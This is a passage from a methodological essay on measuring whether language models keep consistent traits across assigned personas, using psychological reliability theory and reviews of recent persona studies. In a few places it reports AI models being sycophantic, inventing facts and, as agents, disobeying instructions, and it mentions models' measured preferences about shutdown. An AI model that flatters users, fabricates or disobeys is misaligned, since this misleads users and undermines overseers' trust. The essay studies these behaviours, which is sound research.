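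A recurring profile lets the tester attribute D's boldness as the accountant to the combination of that network and that persona, but it does not explain the boldness. Perhaps D takes more risks when its character handles large sums of money, as accountants and heiresses do. The tester could check this by predicting that D will also be bold as a treasurer but not as a gardener, and then running both personas. Mischel and Shoda defined their camp situations by meaning for a similar reason.

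### Case 3: every network scores 9

Networks F, G and H score 9 under all four personas, which is complete absolute invariance, at least on this task. But we can't compute any correlation between networks, because every score equals the average and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

The tester can report that all three networks behaved cautiously with every persona, but not that caution is a trait of F, because the results don't distinguish F from G or H. The task may have had only one sensible answer, the networks may have learned the same habit from similar training, or the scoring may have been too coarse to detect differences between them.

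Hung (2026) found something close to this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, which varied the wording of questions rather than the persona. Hung asked eight models about fifteen outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five prompt formats. For four of the outcomes, differences between models accounted for none of the variance.

Real scores usually vary a little by chance, so a tester can normally compute a correlation even when networks are nearly identical. The correlation will be close to zero, which is easy to mistake for erratic behaviour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that a measure ranks individuals less reliably when they are more alike, even if measurement error stays the same. If the error variance is 1, reliability is 4/5, or .80, when the variance between individuals is 4, and .20 when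 it is 0.25.

Their best-known example is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Every attempt to replicate it in a large collaborative project succeeded. Yet Krajcsi (2026) writes in *Reliability and statistical power* that the size of a person's Stroop effect often correlates only weakly with its size on a second occasion. The effect is dependable because nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, which also makes it hard to rank people by its size.

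Krajcsi blames much of the confusion on the word "reliability", which can mean either how much noise a measurement contains or how large that noise is compared with the differences between individuals. A tester who finds a low correlation between personas should therefore check how widely scores spread across networks and how much each network's score varies between runs, to tell whether the networks are noisy or are steady but almost the same.

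### Sameness and difference are separate claims

Researchers who study human traits test whether individuals differ consistently. Case 1 passes this test, which can't be applied to case 3. Persona-invariance tests often check whether behaviour stays the same, which is true of case 3 but not case 1. A tester who finds constant behaviour therefore hasn't shown a trait in the sense used in human research.

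Psychologists also don't hold people to a standard of constant behaviour. Krahé cites Kenrick and Funder, who call that standard a "straw man" that even defenders of traits reject.

A company that deploys a network may still need the absolute kind. If the company requires a caution score of at least 6 from every character its customers might invent, network A fails as the sailor and as the heiress, even though it is more cautious than B and C.

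| Pattern, if it recurs on fresh runs | What a tester can attribute |
|---|---|
| Scores change with the persona, and the networks keep their order | The change to the persona, and a consistent difference to these networks |
| Averages are equal, and the profiles have different shapes | Distinctive reactions to particular combinations of network and persona |
| All networks have the same score under every persona | Constant behaviour on this task, but no difference between networks |
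| Each network has its own constant score, such as 9, 6 and 3 | Both constant behaviour and a consistent difference between networks |

Even when a correlation can be computed, it can hide consistent networks in a mixed group, just as it can hide consistent people. Suppose one network scores 7 as both the librarian and the heiress, another scores 3 as both, a third drops from 7 to 3, and a fourth rises from 3 to 7. The correlation across the four networks is zero, even though the first two are consistent.

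Asendorpf (1990), in *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, offers a way to see who is responsible. Each individual gets a score of

$$I = 1 - \frac{(z_x - z_y)^2}{2}$$

where *z*ₓ and *z*ᵧ are the individual's standardised scores on the two measures. The average of these values over the group equals the correlation. In the example, the two steady networks score 1 and the two that swap places score −1, which averages to zero.

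Asendorpf applied the coefficient to 68 preschool children whose shyness correlated .40 over a year. One very shy child hardly changed and had a coefficient of .96. Another child's shyness fell from 2.32 standard deviations above the average to 1.77 below it, which gave a coefficient of −7.36. Describing the children as moderately consistent, based on the .40 correlation, would be wrong for both of them.

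### Repeat runs within each persona

A tester who runs each persona once can't tell whether a difference between personas is due to chance. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) generated three text samples per persona and calculated what share of the variation in seven text features came from differences between personas. The average share was .505 for the most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, and .166 for the least consistent, MiniMax-M2-Her. Most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's text was therefore random variation between samples from the same persona.

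These shares roughly indicate how many runs a tester needs. Reaching a reliability of .80 would take an average over about four runs per persona for Qwen3-4B and about twenty for MiniMax-M2-Her, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The figures are for features of writing style, so a tester who scores caution would have to estimate the noise again.

The runs should also use new tasks of the same kind, because restarting one dilemma doesn't measure temporal stability.

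The persona must still be in effect when the tester takes the measurement. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, in long conversations, expressions typical of the persona became rarer and those typical of the model without a persona became more common. Brennan and Cheong warn that differences which look vivid in a character's opening turns may disappear when the topic or stakes change. If three networks all score 9 after a hundred exchanges, the tester may have measured their default assistants rather than the persona. Starting a new conversation for each task reduces this problem.

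### Scores standardised within each persona

If every network becomes less cautious when playing the heiress, that drop is not part of any network's signature. Standardising scores within each persona removes it, just as the camp researchers removed the usual effect of teasing or praise. In case 1, A then scores +1 under every persona, B scores 0 and C scores −1.

This step fails in the other two cases. In case 3 the standard deviation is zero, so the tester can't divide by it. Case 2 has only two networks, so one will always be as far above the average as the other is below it. Their standardised profiles will be mirror images whatever the networks do, so the tester can't learn anything from their "opposite shapes" without adding more networks.

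Standardising also hides A's drop from 8 to 4, which a safety team would want to know about. The tester should report the original scores as well.

No statistical adjustment helps if the score measures different things under different personas. Krahé makes this point about age. An aggressive child may hit a classmate or break a toy, but a researcher who looked for the same acts twenty years later would miss most adult aggression. Caution can also take different forms across personas. A cautious doctor refers a patient to a specialist, while a cautious burglar checks for cameras. Under a scoring guide that rewards refusing to act, the burglar would score as reckless for going ahead with the job, however carefully he planned it.

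### Prediction for personas the tester has not used

Users can invent any character, so a tester usually wants to draw conclusions about personas that were not in the test. Averaging can make the evidence for those conclusions look stronger than it is.

Suppose networks' caution scores under one persona correlate .20, on average, with their scores under another. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their average scores over ten personas should correlate .71 with their average scores over ten others. But the correlation between two single personas still averages .20, so the networks' ranking as librarians predicts their ranking as heiresses no better than before.

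The ten-persona average predicts the score under a new persona somewhat better than a single persona does, with a correlation of about .38. An average over unlimited personas would reach only .45. The last column below shows how often a tester would correctly pick the more cautious of two randomly chosen networks, if the scores follow bell curves.

| What the tester knows | What the tester predicts | Correlation | Correct picks |
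|---|---|---|---|
| Scores under one persona | Scores under one new persona | .20 | 56% |
| Averages over ten personas | Scores under one new persona | .38 | 62% |
| Averages over ten personas | Averages over ten new personas | .71 | 75% |

A company whose product has one character should therefore test the networks with that character, while one whose users invent thousands can rely more on the average.

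The direct way to check such predictions is to rank the models on some personas and see whether the ranking holds for the others. Hung's study suggests that it may not, although the study concerns question formats rather than personas. How a model ranked the fifteen outcomes depended so heavily on the format that the generalisability coefficient was only .348 with five formats. Raising it to .80 would take about 38 formats.

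Adding more questions can't make up for having too few personas. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in a score calculated from their internal activations. With one set of test items and one wrapper (the text around the items), the relative coefficient was .018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to .021, while an unlimited number of wrappers would raise it to .541. If personas behave like wrappers, putting fifty dilemmas to each of twenty personas will reveal much more about a model than putting a thousand dilemmas to one persona.

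The personas also have to be reasonably independent. The 36 wrappers in that study came from crossing two sets of six. Treating them as 36 independent draws gave a coefficient of .629, but accounting for the crossed structure reduced it to .257. A tester who creates 36 personas by crossing six occupations with six temperaments will have the same problem.

Any prediction applies only to personas like those in the sample. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 100 personas from an earlier large collection, including a blockchain product manager and a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. A ranking of models based on such personas may predict how the models behave as a different tour guide, but it is weak evidence about how they would behave as a blackmailer.

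### Personas that leave the behaviour open

A persona that specifies how cautious a network should be acts like a strong situation, so the network can look consistent without having the disposition the tester wants to measure. Locke (2017) points out that shared rules about how to behave can likewise make a person's conduct similar in two situations without any personal disposition behind it, and so estimates dispositions only after controlling for those rules.

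With networks, the danger is that a tester mistakes obedience for caution. Suppose three networks differ only in how closely they follow a persona prompt:

| Network | Personas described as careful | Personas described as reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Most obedient | 9 | 1 |
| Moderately obedient | 7 | 3 |
| Least obedient | 5 | 5 |

A tester who uses only careful personas will rank the networks in the same order every time and may conclude that the most obedient network is the most cautious. Adding reckless personas reverses the order. If the most obedient network really were more cautious, it would tend to score higher on caution under both kinds of persona.

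Deleting words such as "careful" may not be enough, because a model can infer the expected behaviour from the rest of the description. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked fifteen attitude questions of 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the attributes of one real person in the European Social Survey. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 61.7% of the variance in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.8% in those from GPT-5-mini, compared with 19.2% for the real people.

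The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the leading attribute, the second-ranked one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. Without the three dominant attributes, the persona still explained about half as much variation as before.

Their experiment concerned survey opinions, so applying it to cautious behaviour is an extrapolation. It suggests that a tester who deletes "careful" from a description should also consider whether "retired safety inspector" implies caution. The tester can check by showing the descriptions, without the task, to people who don't know what the test measures and asking how cautious each character would be. If they all give the same answer for a character, its description probably determines the behaviour.

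### Few networks, many of them related

Newcomb studied 51 boys, but a tester may have only five or ten networks, and correlations over so few are unreliable. With two networks, the correlation between personas is always 1 or −1 unless the networks' scores tie. With three, unrelated scores correlate at .90 or higher about one time in seven.

In case 1, the three networks keep the same order under all four personas. If the order were random each time, this would happen about once in 216 tests. It is therefore good evidence that A is more cautious than B and C under personas like these, and better evidence than any single correlation. But three networks can't show how much networks in general differ in caution, just as three boys can't show how much boys in general differ in talkativeness.

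Missing scores can shrink the group of models further. Hung dropped three of the eight models from the main analysis, including Claude, because they gave too few answers that could be scored. In a persona test, a model might refuse to play the heiress, and dropping it for incomplete data could remove the most cautious model in the sample.

Networks are also less independent than boys from different families. Many learn from overlapping text, and developers often build one network from another's weights. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and Hardy and Kim think common pretraining may explain this. When F, G and H all score 9, their scores may therefore all reflect the same inherited habit.

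If sixteen networks' scores correlated .50 because of shared ancestry, their average would provide about as much information on networks in general as the average score of two unrelated networks. A tester should at least group networks by the weights they started from and check whether a result holds between groups as well as within them.

Comparing related networks can help show where a difference comes from. Hung's sample includes Llama 3.1 70B and a Hermes model that share base weights and differ only in post-training. If two such networks had reliably different caution scores under the same personas, the tester could attribute the difference to post-training. If their scores matched, the cause could be either the shared base or similar post-training.

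## Experiments that vary both network and persona

Several research groups have run different networks with different personas, but their results seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, the network accounted for about 32% of the variance and the persona for 6%. In another, the persona accounted for about 90% and the network for less than 3%. The difference comes mostly from what each group measured and how much its personas varied.

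### Rank order among simulated characters

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) applied psychology's measures of consistency to language models. Its researchers knew of no earlier study of how stable a model's values are. Testers had usually asked a model many questions in the same minimal context. The researchers instead simulated conversations on different topics, and used a standard values questionnaire and behavioural tasks to measure which values the model expressed in each.

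They calculated rank-order stability, which is how consistently individuals keep their rank relative to one another on a value from one conversation to the next, and ipsative stability, which is how consistently one individual orders its own values across conversations.

The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. But when the networks played assigned personas, rank-order stability was low, meaning that a character's rank on a value such as tradition in one conversation poorly predicted its rank in the next. Stability fell further as conversations grew longer.

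In that part of the study, the characters correspond to people and the topics to situations. It therefore shows that the characters' ranking changed across topics, but it doesn't show whether the networks' ranking holds when the character changes. The networks are also several generations old.

### Forty unfinished stories

Zhang and colleagues designed ANIMASK to compare how much the persona and the network influence individual choices. They took twenty English short stories published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the networks could continue them from memory. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through, wrote persona prompts for the main characters, and had one network play all of them for the rest of the story. Other language models simulated the world around the characters, determining the consequences of their actions and when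 the story ended.

Six networks each played all forty stories: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Their versions were flatter and cooler than the originals. The human authors resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories, whereas only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six replays she has neither accepted nor refused it by the end.

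The personas didn't cause this. When GPT-5.5 played the stories without them, it departed from the originals in the same direction, and went further on two of the four measures. The network is the most obvious explanation, but the world could also be responsible, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in every replay. A world that kept putting off decisive events could have held back all six networks alike. The choices are better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues changed the persona there while keeping the world and the story so far the same.

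### Adherence and efficacy

A judge model picked out 3,846 decision points in the replays and placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross (use force, threats, coercion, theft or deception). With the action hidden, the judge also read the persona and the situation and named the step that fit the persona, plus a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported it. The network then repeated each decision with only the character's name, location and factual memories. This shows how the network's default assistant character acts in those circumstances, not how a network without a character would act.

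The main results cover the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed a series of interviews about who they were. Zhang and colleagues report two measures. **Adherence** is the share of decisions in which the action fell within the range the persona supports. **Efficacy** is the share in which the action fell within that range and also differed from the default. Out of every 100 decisions by GPT-5.5's characters, the figures work out as follows:

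| | Same step as the default | Different step from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Within the persona's range | 69 | 17 |
| Outside the persona's range | 6 | 8 |

The character followed its persona in 86% of decisions (adherence), but the persona changed the decision in only 17% (efficacy). Adherence overstates the persona's effect because it includes the other 69%, in which the network would have taken the same step without the persona.

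The other networks gave similar results. Adherence ranged from 80% to 86%, and efficacy from 16% to 18%, except for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose efficacy was 7%. On about three choices in four, the default already fell within the range that the persona accepts. A study that measures only adherence would therefore attribute many choices to the persona that the persona didn't change.

Efficacy probably understates the persona's influence, though, because the earlier text still reflects the persona after the description is removed. The scale is also coarse. If a character lies with her persona and steals without it, both actions count as crossing a line, so the persona appears to have had no effect.

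### Is the network the cautious one?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is more cautious than the persona where the two differ. Without the persona, the network chose a weaker step than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and a stronger step in about one in ten. The network was therefore more cautious in about five of every eight decisions where they differed, so the conclusion holds only as a tendency.

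The results for each kind of call, pooled over the six networks, show a more complicated pattern. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, since every action has one of the five labels.

| The persona calls for | Share of decisions | Action matches the call | Action is weaker | Action is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
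| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

When their persona called for crossing a line, characters held back 20% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a ceiling set by the network. But crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any departure from it has to be downward. At the bottom of the scale, characters whose persona called for yielding pushed harder a third of the time. Weighted by how often personas called for each level of action, characters with the persona in place fell short of what it called for in about 7% of actions and went too far in about 10%.

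These figures fit a pull towards the middle better than a ceiling. Labelling errors could produce some of that pull, because a mistake at either end of the scale can only move a figure inward. The networks weren't especially timid by default either. Without the persona, they crossed a line at 66% of the points where the persona called for it.

When a persona called for crossing a line, GPT-5.5's characters did so 64% of the time, compared with 79% to 87% for the other networks. However, each network faced decisions from its own replays, and the personas called for crossing a line at 11% of GPT-5.5's decision points and 25% of Gemini's. GPT-5.5's lower rate may therefore partly reflect which dilemmas its characters faced.

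### Personas rotated through a social network

Roytburg and Ippolito measured how many comments agents attract from one another. They simulated a small social media site with personas from Moltbook, a real site for AI agents, and rotated the personas across five open-weight networks of similar size. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small.

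The table gives the shares of variance in comments per post. The cross-validated figures come from fitting the statistical model to part of the data and predicting the rest. This lowers the figure for a factor with many categories if it fits only chance patterns.

| Networks in each simulation | Network | Persona | Network, cross-validated | Persona, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
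| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative share means that predictions based on the persona were worse than guessing the average for everyone. In the four-way simulations, knowing which character wrote a post did not help predict how many comments it would get, but knowing the network helped considerably.

The four-way figures come from 24 runs that used only two random seeds. The seed determines which personas take part and how the researchers divide them into groups, so the runs are 12 rotations of each of two draws rather than 24 independent experiments. Nearly all of the network's share of the variance also comes from one network, gpt-oss-20b. Whether an agent ran on that network accounts for 28.8% of the variance.

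Roytburg and Ippolito think a network's influence may grow as the number of networks increases. But variance shares depend on which networks are in the sample, and every run behind the four-way figures included both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular network, and Magistral-Small, the least popular. Only one of the ten possible pairs of the five networks contains both, and three contain neither. This difference in composition may account for part of the rise from 10% to 32%.

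The networks mostly kept their ranks as the personas changed, which is what a psychologist would look for in a trait. Gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 21 of the 24 runs, and Magistral-Small came last in 23. Gpt-oss-20b also led in 58 of 63 four-way runs with various line-ups, but Magistral-Small's last place depended more on its rivals, since Google's Gemma usually came last when it took part.

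The networks seem to differ in how they write. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the five networks had written a single post or comment 92% of the time. It picked the right persona out of 43 about 33% of the time, against 2% by chance, so the agents were playing their characters. But once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the length and style of posts, knowing the network or the persona added 1% or less to the prediction. Adjusting for length alone cut gpt-oss-20b's lead over the average agent from 0.90 to 0.46 standard deviations.

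The results also depended on the site's rules. Roytburg and Ippolito stopped any network from posting much more than its share. When they lifted this limit, the GLM-4 network wrote about three quarters or more of all posts, and in a three-way simulation it replaced gpt-oss-20b as the most popular network. The advantage gpt-oss-20b had under the limit was real, but it is narrow for a trait because it depended on that rule.

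### Personas that explain 90% of the variance

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Stable Personas*. They told seven networks to play someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and added a condition with no persona. Each network described a typical workday in character and then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models, which hadn't seen the persona prompts, rated the description on the observer version of the same scale. The researchers repeated each combination of network, persona and prompt wording about 50 times.

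| Source of variance | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Network | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The repetitions make these figures much less vulnerable to chance than those from Roytburg and Ippolito's four-way runs. In a second experiment, with conversations of 18 turns, the persona's share was 90.8% in self-reports and 80.3% in observer ratings. The network's share of the observer ratings was 4.0%, compared with less than 3% in the first experiment.

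The statistical model gives each network a single adjustment that applies to every persona. If a network understates moderate symptoms but plays the other personas as other networks do, the difference is counted mostly under "everything else". Such differences did occur in the moderate role, where observers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 10.0 and GPT 5.1 an average of 18.6. Even if all of "everything else" came from networks, it would add only 7 percentage points to their share.

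The networks ranked differently across these personas, at least at the top and bottom. In the moderate role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the fewest symptoms and GPT OSS 120B the most. In the high role, Llama 3.3 70B reported the fewest and Gemini 3 Pro the most.

### Why the two results differ

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used diagnostic criteria to describe ADHD symptoms in their prompts, then measured those symptoms with a questionnaire. A network that can follow instructions will score low in the low-symptom role and high in the high-symptom role, just as nearly everyone behaves alike in a strong situation. Roytburg and Ippolito's personas gave agents subjects to write about, such as market analysis or security audits, but didn't specify how many comments each agent should attract, so differences between networks could show up in the comment counts.

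The ADHD personas were also very far apart. Observer ratings averaged 0.35 for the low role, 15.6 for the moderate and 20.0 for the high, with standard deviations of 1.9, 3.8 and 2.7. From these figures alone, the persona's share of the variance is about 89%. If the researchers had left out the low role, the two remaining averages would each lie 2.2 points from their midpoint. The variance between personas would then be 2.2² = 4.8 and the average variance within them 11.0, so the persona's share would be 4.8/(4.8 + 11.0), or about 30%.

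Any network would have behaved the same way. In that smaller comparison, the choice of network could matter more than the choice of persona. GPT 5.1 playing someone with moderate symptoms was rated higher (18.6) than Llama 3.3 70B playing someone with severe ones (16.5). The self-reports are more robust because the moderate and severe roles were further apart there. The same calculation attributes 71% to the persona.

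A study on the real Moltbook shows the same dependence on extreme personas. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on the site for a week and concluded that personality instructions had the strongest effect on behaviour. Their clearest evidence was the average length of a post or comment:

| What varied | Average length in words |
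|---|---|
| Persona, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Oracle 9, Mirror 84, Contrarian 122, Explainer 261 |
| Network, all with the default persona | Gemini 2.5 Flash 92, GPT 5.4 96, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Sonnet 4.6 191, Opus 4.7 216 |

The longest persona average is 28 times the shortest, while the longest network average is 2.3 times the shortest. But the Oracle was instructed to speak rarely. Without the Oracle and the Explainer, the ratio between the personas falls to 1.4, and the network becomes the stronger influence.

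Wilson and colleagues changed one factor at a time, with a single agent in each condition, so they can't say whether Opus 4.7 would also have written nine words as the Oracle. The agents with different networks also received a slightly different standing instruction, which didn't mention personality. The study usefully illustrates the sampling problem but is weak evidence about how much network and persona each matter in general.

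### Persona collapse

The balance can change from one task to another, even with the same networks and personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* gave eight networks 1,144 personas built from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and occupation, along with a low, neutral or high level on each of five personality traits. The researchers use the term "persona collapse" for cases where characters who should differ behave alike, so that the simulated population is less varied than a human one.

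On a personality questionnaire, most networks followed the assigned traits closely. The correlation between the assigned level and the resulting score was above .90 for five of the eight. These networks also exaggerated the differences between characters. For Qwen3-32B, characters assigned high and low levels of a trait scored an average of 13.7 standard deviations apart.

The paper calls a gap of 2 huge by human standards, a benchmark drawn from comparisons such as one demographic group with another. Groups sorted by the trait itself would differ more. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds lie about 4 standard deviations apart on the same measure. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still more than three times that, and the gap exceeded 6 in every network that followed its personas closely.

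The characters also missed much of the range of human answers. The researchers compared them with 2,058 people in the United States and measured the share who had at least one character with similar answers. That share ranged from 80% for Qwen3-4B to 6% for MiniMax-M2-Her. Even Qwen3-4B's characters varied in only about half as many independent ways as the people did. Adding more personas barely helped, and extra training for role-play made the match worse, with Llama-3.1-8B's share falling from 47% to 16%.

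The same personas had much less effect on moral judgements. Characters rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale, and their assigned politics accounted for at most 0.5% of the variance in any network's ratings. For each of 17 scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating whichever of the 1,144 characters it played. A tester who used only the personality questionnaire would conclude that the persona controls Qwen3-4B's answers, the opposite of what they would conclude from the moral scenarios alone.

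The networks also did not collapse consistently across tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, chose the middle answer 84% of the time on the personality questionnaire and used the narrowest range of the eight networks, but on the moral scenarios it used the widest. The rank correlation between the two tasks in how much of the answer scale each network used is only .14, but it rises to .71 when CoSER-Llama-8B is left out. With so few networks, whether variety in answers looks like a trait depends on one unusual case. The sample also contains no base models and none of the leading commercial models.

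## Questionnaire answers against behaviour

Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers followed its persona prompts far more closely than its moral judgements did. Many persona studies use only questionnaires, which are quick and easy to score. The dispute is whether a model's self-reports can replace observations of its behaviour. In people, self-reports and behaviour correlate only weakly, at about .20 to .30, a range known as Mischel's personality coefficient.

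### Agreeable answers, unchanged choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-descriptions with behaviour in twelve networks trained to follow instructions. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six were large, including Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each network filled in the Big Five Inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The researchers used three neutral system prompts, three temperatures (settings for how randomly the software picks tokens) and three runs of each, so every item received 27 answers. They then adapted tasks from psychology:

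| Behaviour | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game |
| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups |
| Overconfidence | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence, which the researchers compared with its accuracy |
| Inconsistency | Rated its confidence in the same answers a second time |
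| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had argued for the opposite choice |

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the predicted direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o matched it 68% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

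These percentages come from a separate analysis of each model, so they mostly show whether a model behaved differently in the settings where it described itself differently. This test is hard to pass because a model that describes itself nearly the same way every time leaves little variation for behaviour to correlate with. Models trained as assistants varied 40% less on the Big Five than their counterparts without that training. Weak associations within a model don't show that questionnaires fail to distinguish one model from another. Han and colleagues also pooled several models, but the results were no more consistent. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models (coefficient −10.5) and with more among the six large ones (6.6).

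The persona experiment is more direct. Han and colleagues told the networks, for example, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". Other prompts described a character who was disciplined, persistent and goal-oriented. They used three styles of prompt, with three sets of keywords in each, and compared the results with those from the neutral prompts. They then used the scores to predict whether a persona was in place. A coefficient of zero means the score doesn't help predict this. The last column below shows the factor by which the odds of a persona are multiplied when the score rises by one standard deviation.

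| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

If scores follow bell curves and half the runs have a persona, an observer could use self-reported agreeableness, which has a coefficient of 3.95, to identify the agreeable runs about 89% of the time. Using sycophancy, for which Han and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.03, the observer would be right about 51% of the time. The 89% is approximate because the self-report analysis included all six traits at once, which splits a persona's effect among overlapping traits. The self-regulated persona, for instance, had larger coefficients for conscientiousness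 (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation.

### Could the tasks have detected a persona?

The effect on sycophancy seems smaller than we should expect, even given that questionnaires predict behaviour only weakly in people. A coefficient of 3.95 corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 standard deviations in self-reported agreeableness. If agreeableness correlated .30 with sycophancy, the top of Mischel's range, sycophancy should rise by 0.75 standard deviations, which would give a coefficient of about 0.8. The highest coefficient Han and colleagues found for sycophancy was 0.32, and only some prompt styles gave a significant result. The comparison is rough because the standard deviations measure variation among model runs rather than people.

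The card game is a weaker test because its prompt states that the goal is to maximise total points. If 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 250, the best choice for any player is to turn over six or seven cards. A disciplined character and the default assistant should agree if both can do the calculation, so identical choices would be little evidence of whether the model had adopted the persona.

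Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts steer "surface-level self-reports". They tested two personas, each on one behaviour, in models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Personas built from traits can affect other behaviour. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network with a hundred agents, each assigned a Big Five profile. Groups with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but split less into separate camps. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, outside raters also saw large differences in what the personas wrote.

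The difference may arise because the questionnaire is the stronger situation, meaning that the prompt determines the answer more directly. A network told that its character is agreeable and compassionate can fill in an agreeableness questionnaire by restating the prompt. When a user disagrees with it about a moral dilemma, it has to work out whether an agreeable character would resist or give in, and its training as an assistant may already favour one response.

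Networks without an assigned character can also behave in ways that contradict their self-descriptions. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 networks rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as obedient and rebellious, and compared the ratings with known failures. Networks that rated themselves as precise also invent facts, and agents built on networks that rated themselves as obedient disobey instructions. This evidence is weaker than Han and colleagues' experiment, since a network can be precise most of the time and still make up a reference.

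### Scores that move with wording, order and history

A questionnaire score is also a poor substitute for behaviour if it depends on how the tester presents the questions. Studies disagree about how stable the scores are. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression*, gave 22 language models eleven questionnaires in Russian and found that the main personality scales hardly changed between runs, while scales for depression and anxiety varied most. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that current models lack the basis for genuine behavioural consistency.

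Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers varied. Fedorinina and colleagues repeated the same prompt and changed only the temperature. According to Bin Tareaf, the instability that Tosato's group reports appears when the tester paraphrases the items, reorders them or includes earlier conversation. A score can therefore repeat almost perfectly under one prompt and still change under another prompt for the same information.

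Tosato and colleagues also tried questionnaires adapted to language models, and the answers were about as unstable as those to the originals. This suggests that the instability doesn't come mainly from items written for people, such as questions about parties.

An earlier workshop paper, *LLMs and Personalities*, found that models' answers to two standard inventories varied substantially when the questions were shuffled. Larger models answered more consistently under most personas, though the pattern depended on the trait and the persona. A tester who gives two personas the same questions in different orders could therefore mistake an order effect for a difference between the personas.

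In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models several versions of the same questionnaires. The models' answers changed more with the wording than people's did, and their scores also varied more when they retook a test.

*Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping earlier questions and answers in the text usually made a network's responses more variable, but made them less variable in large networks that received one question at a time. The second result may reflect repetition rather than a steadier character. When *CAPE* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 with its earlier answers in the text, the network often matched them instead of reasoning about each new question. If it happens to choose "agree" for the first sociability item and then repeats that answer on nine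 more, the ten answers will look highly consistent, although only the first was independent.

Earlier conversation can change a model's questionnaire scores even when it has nothing to do with the test. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had language models play patients and fill in a standard symptom questionnaire. Scores were very steady across separate conversations, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same answer in all 50 runs. But scores rose in four of the five models over nine neutral exchanges within a single conversation. If a tester compared one persona's answers from early in a conversation with another's from later on, the measured difference between them would include this drift.

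### Items that may not apply to a machine

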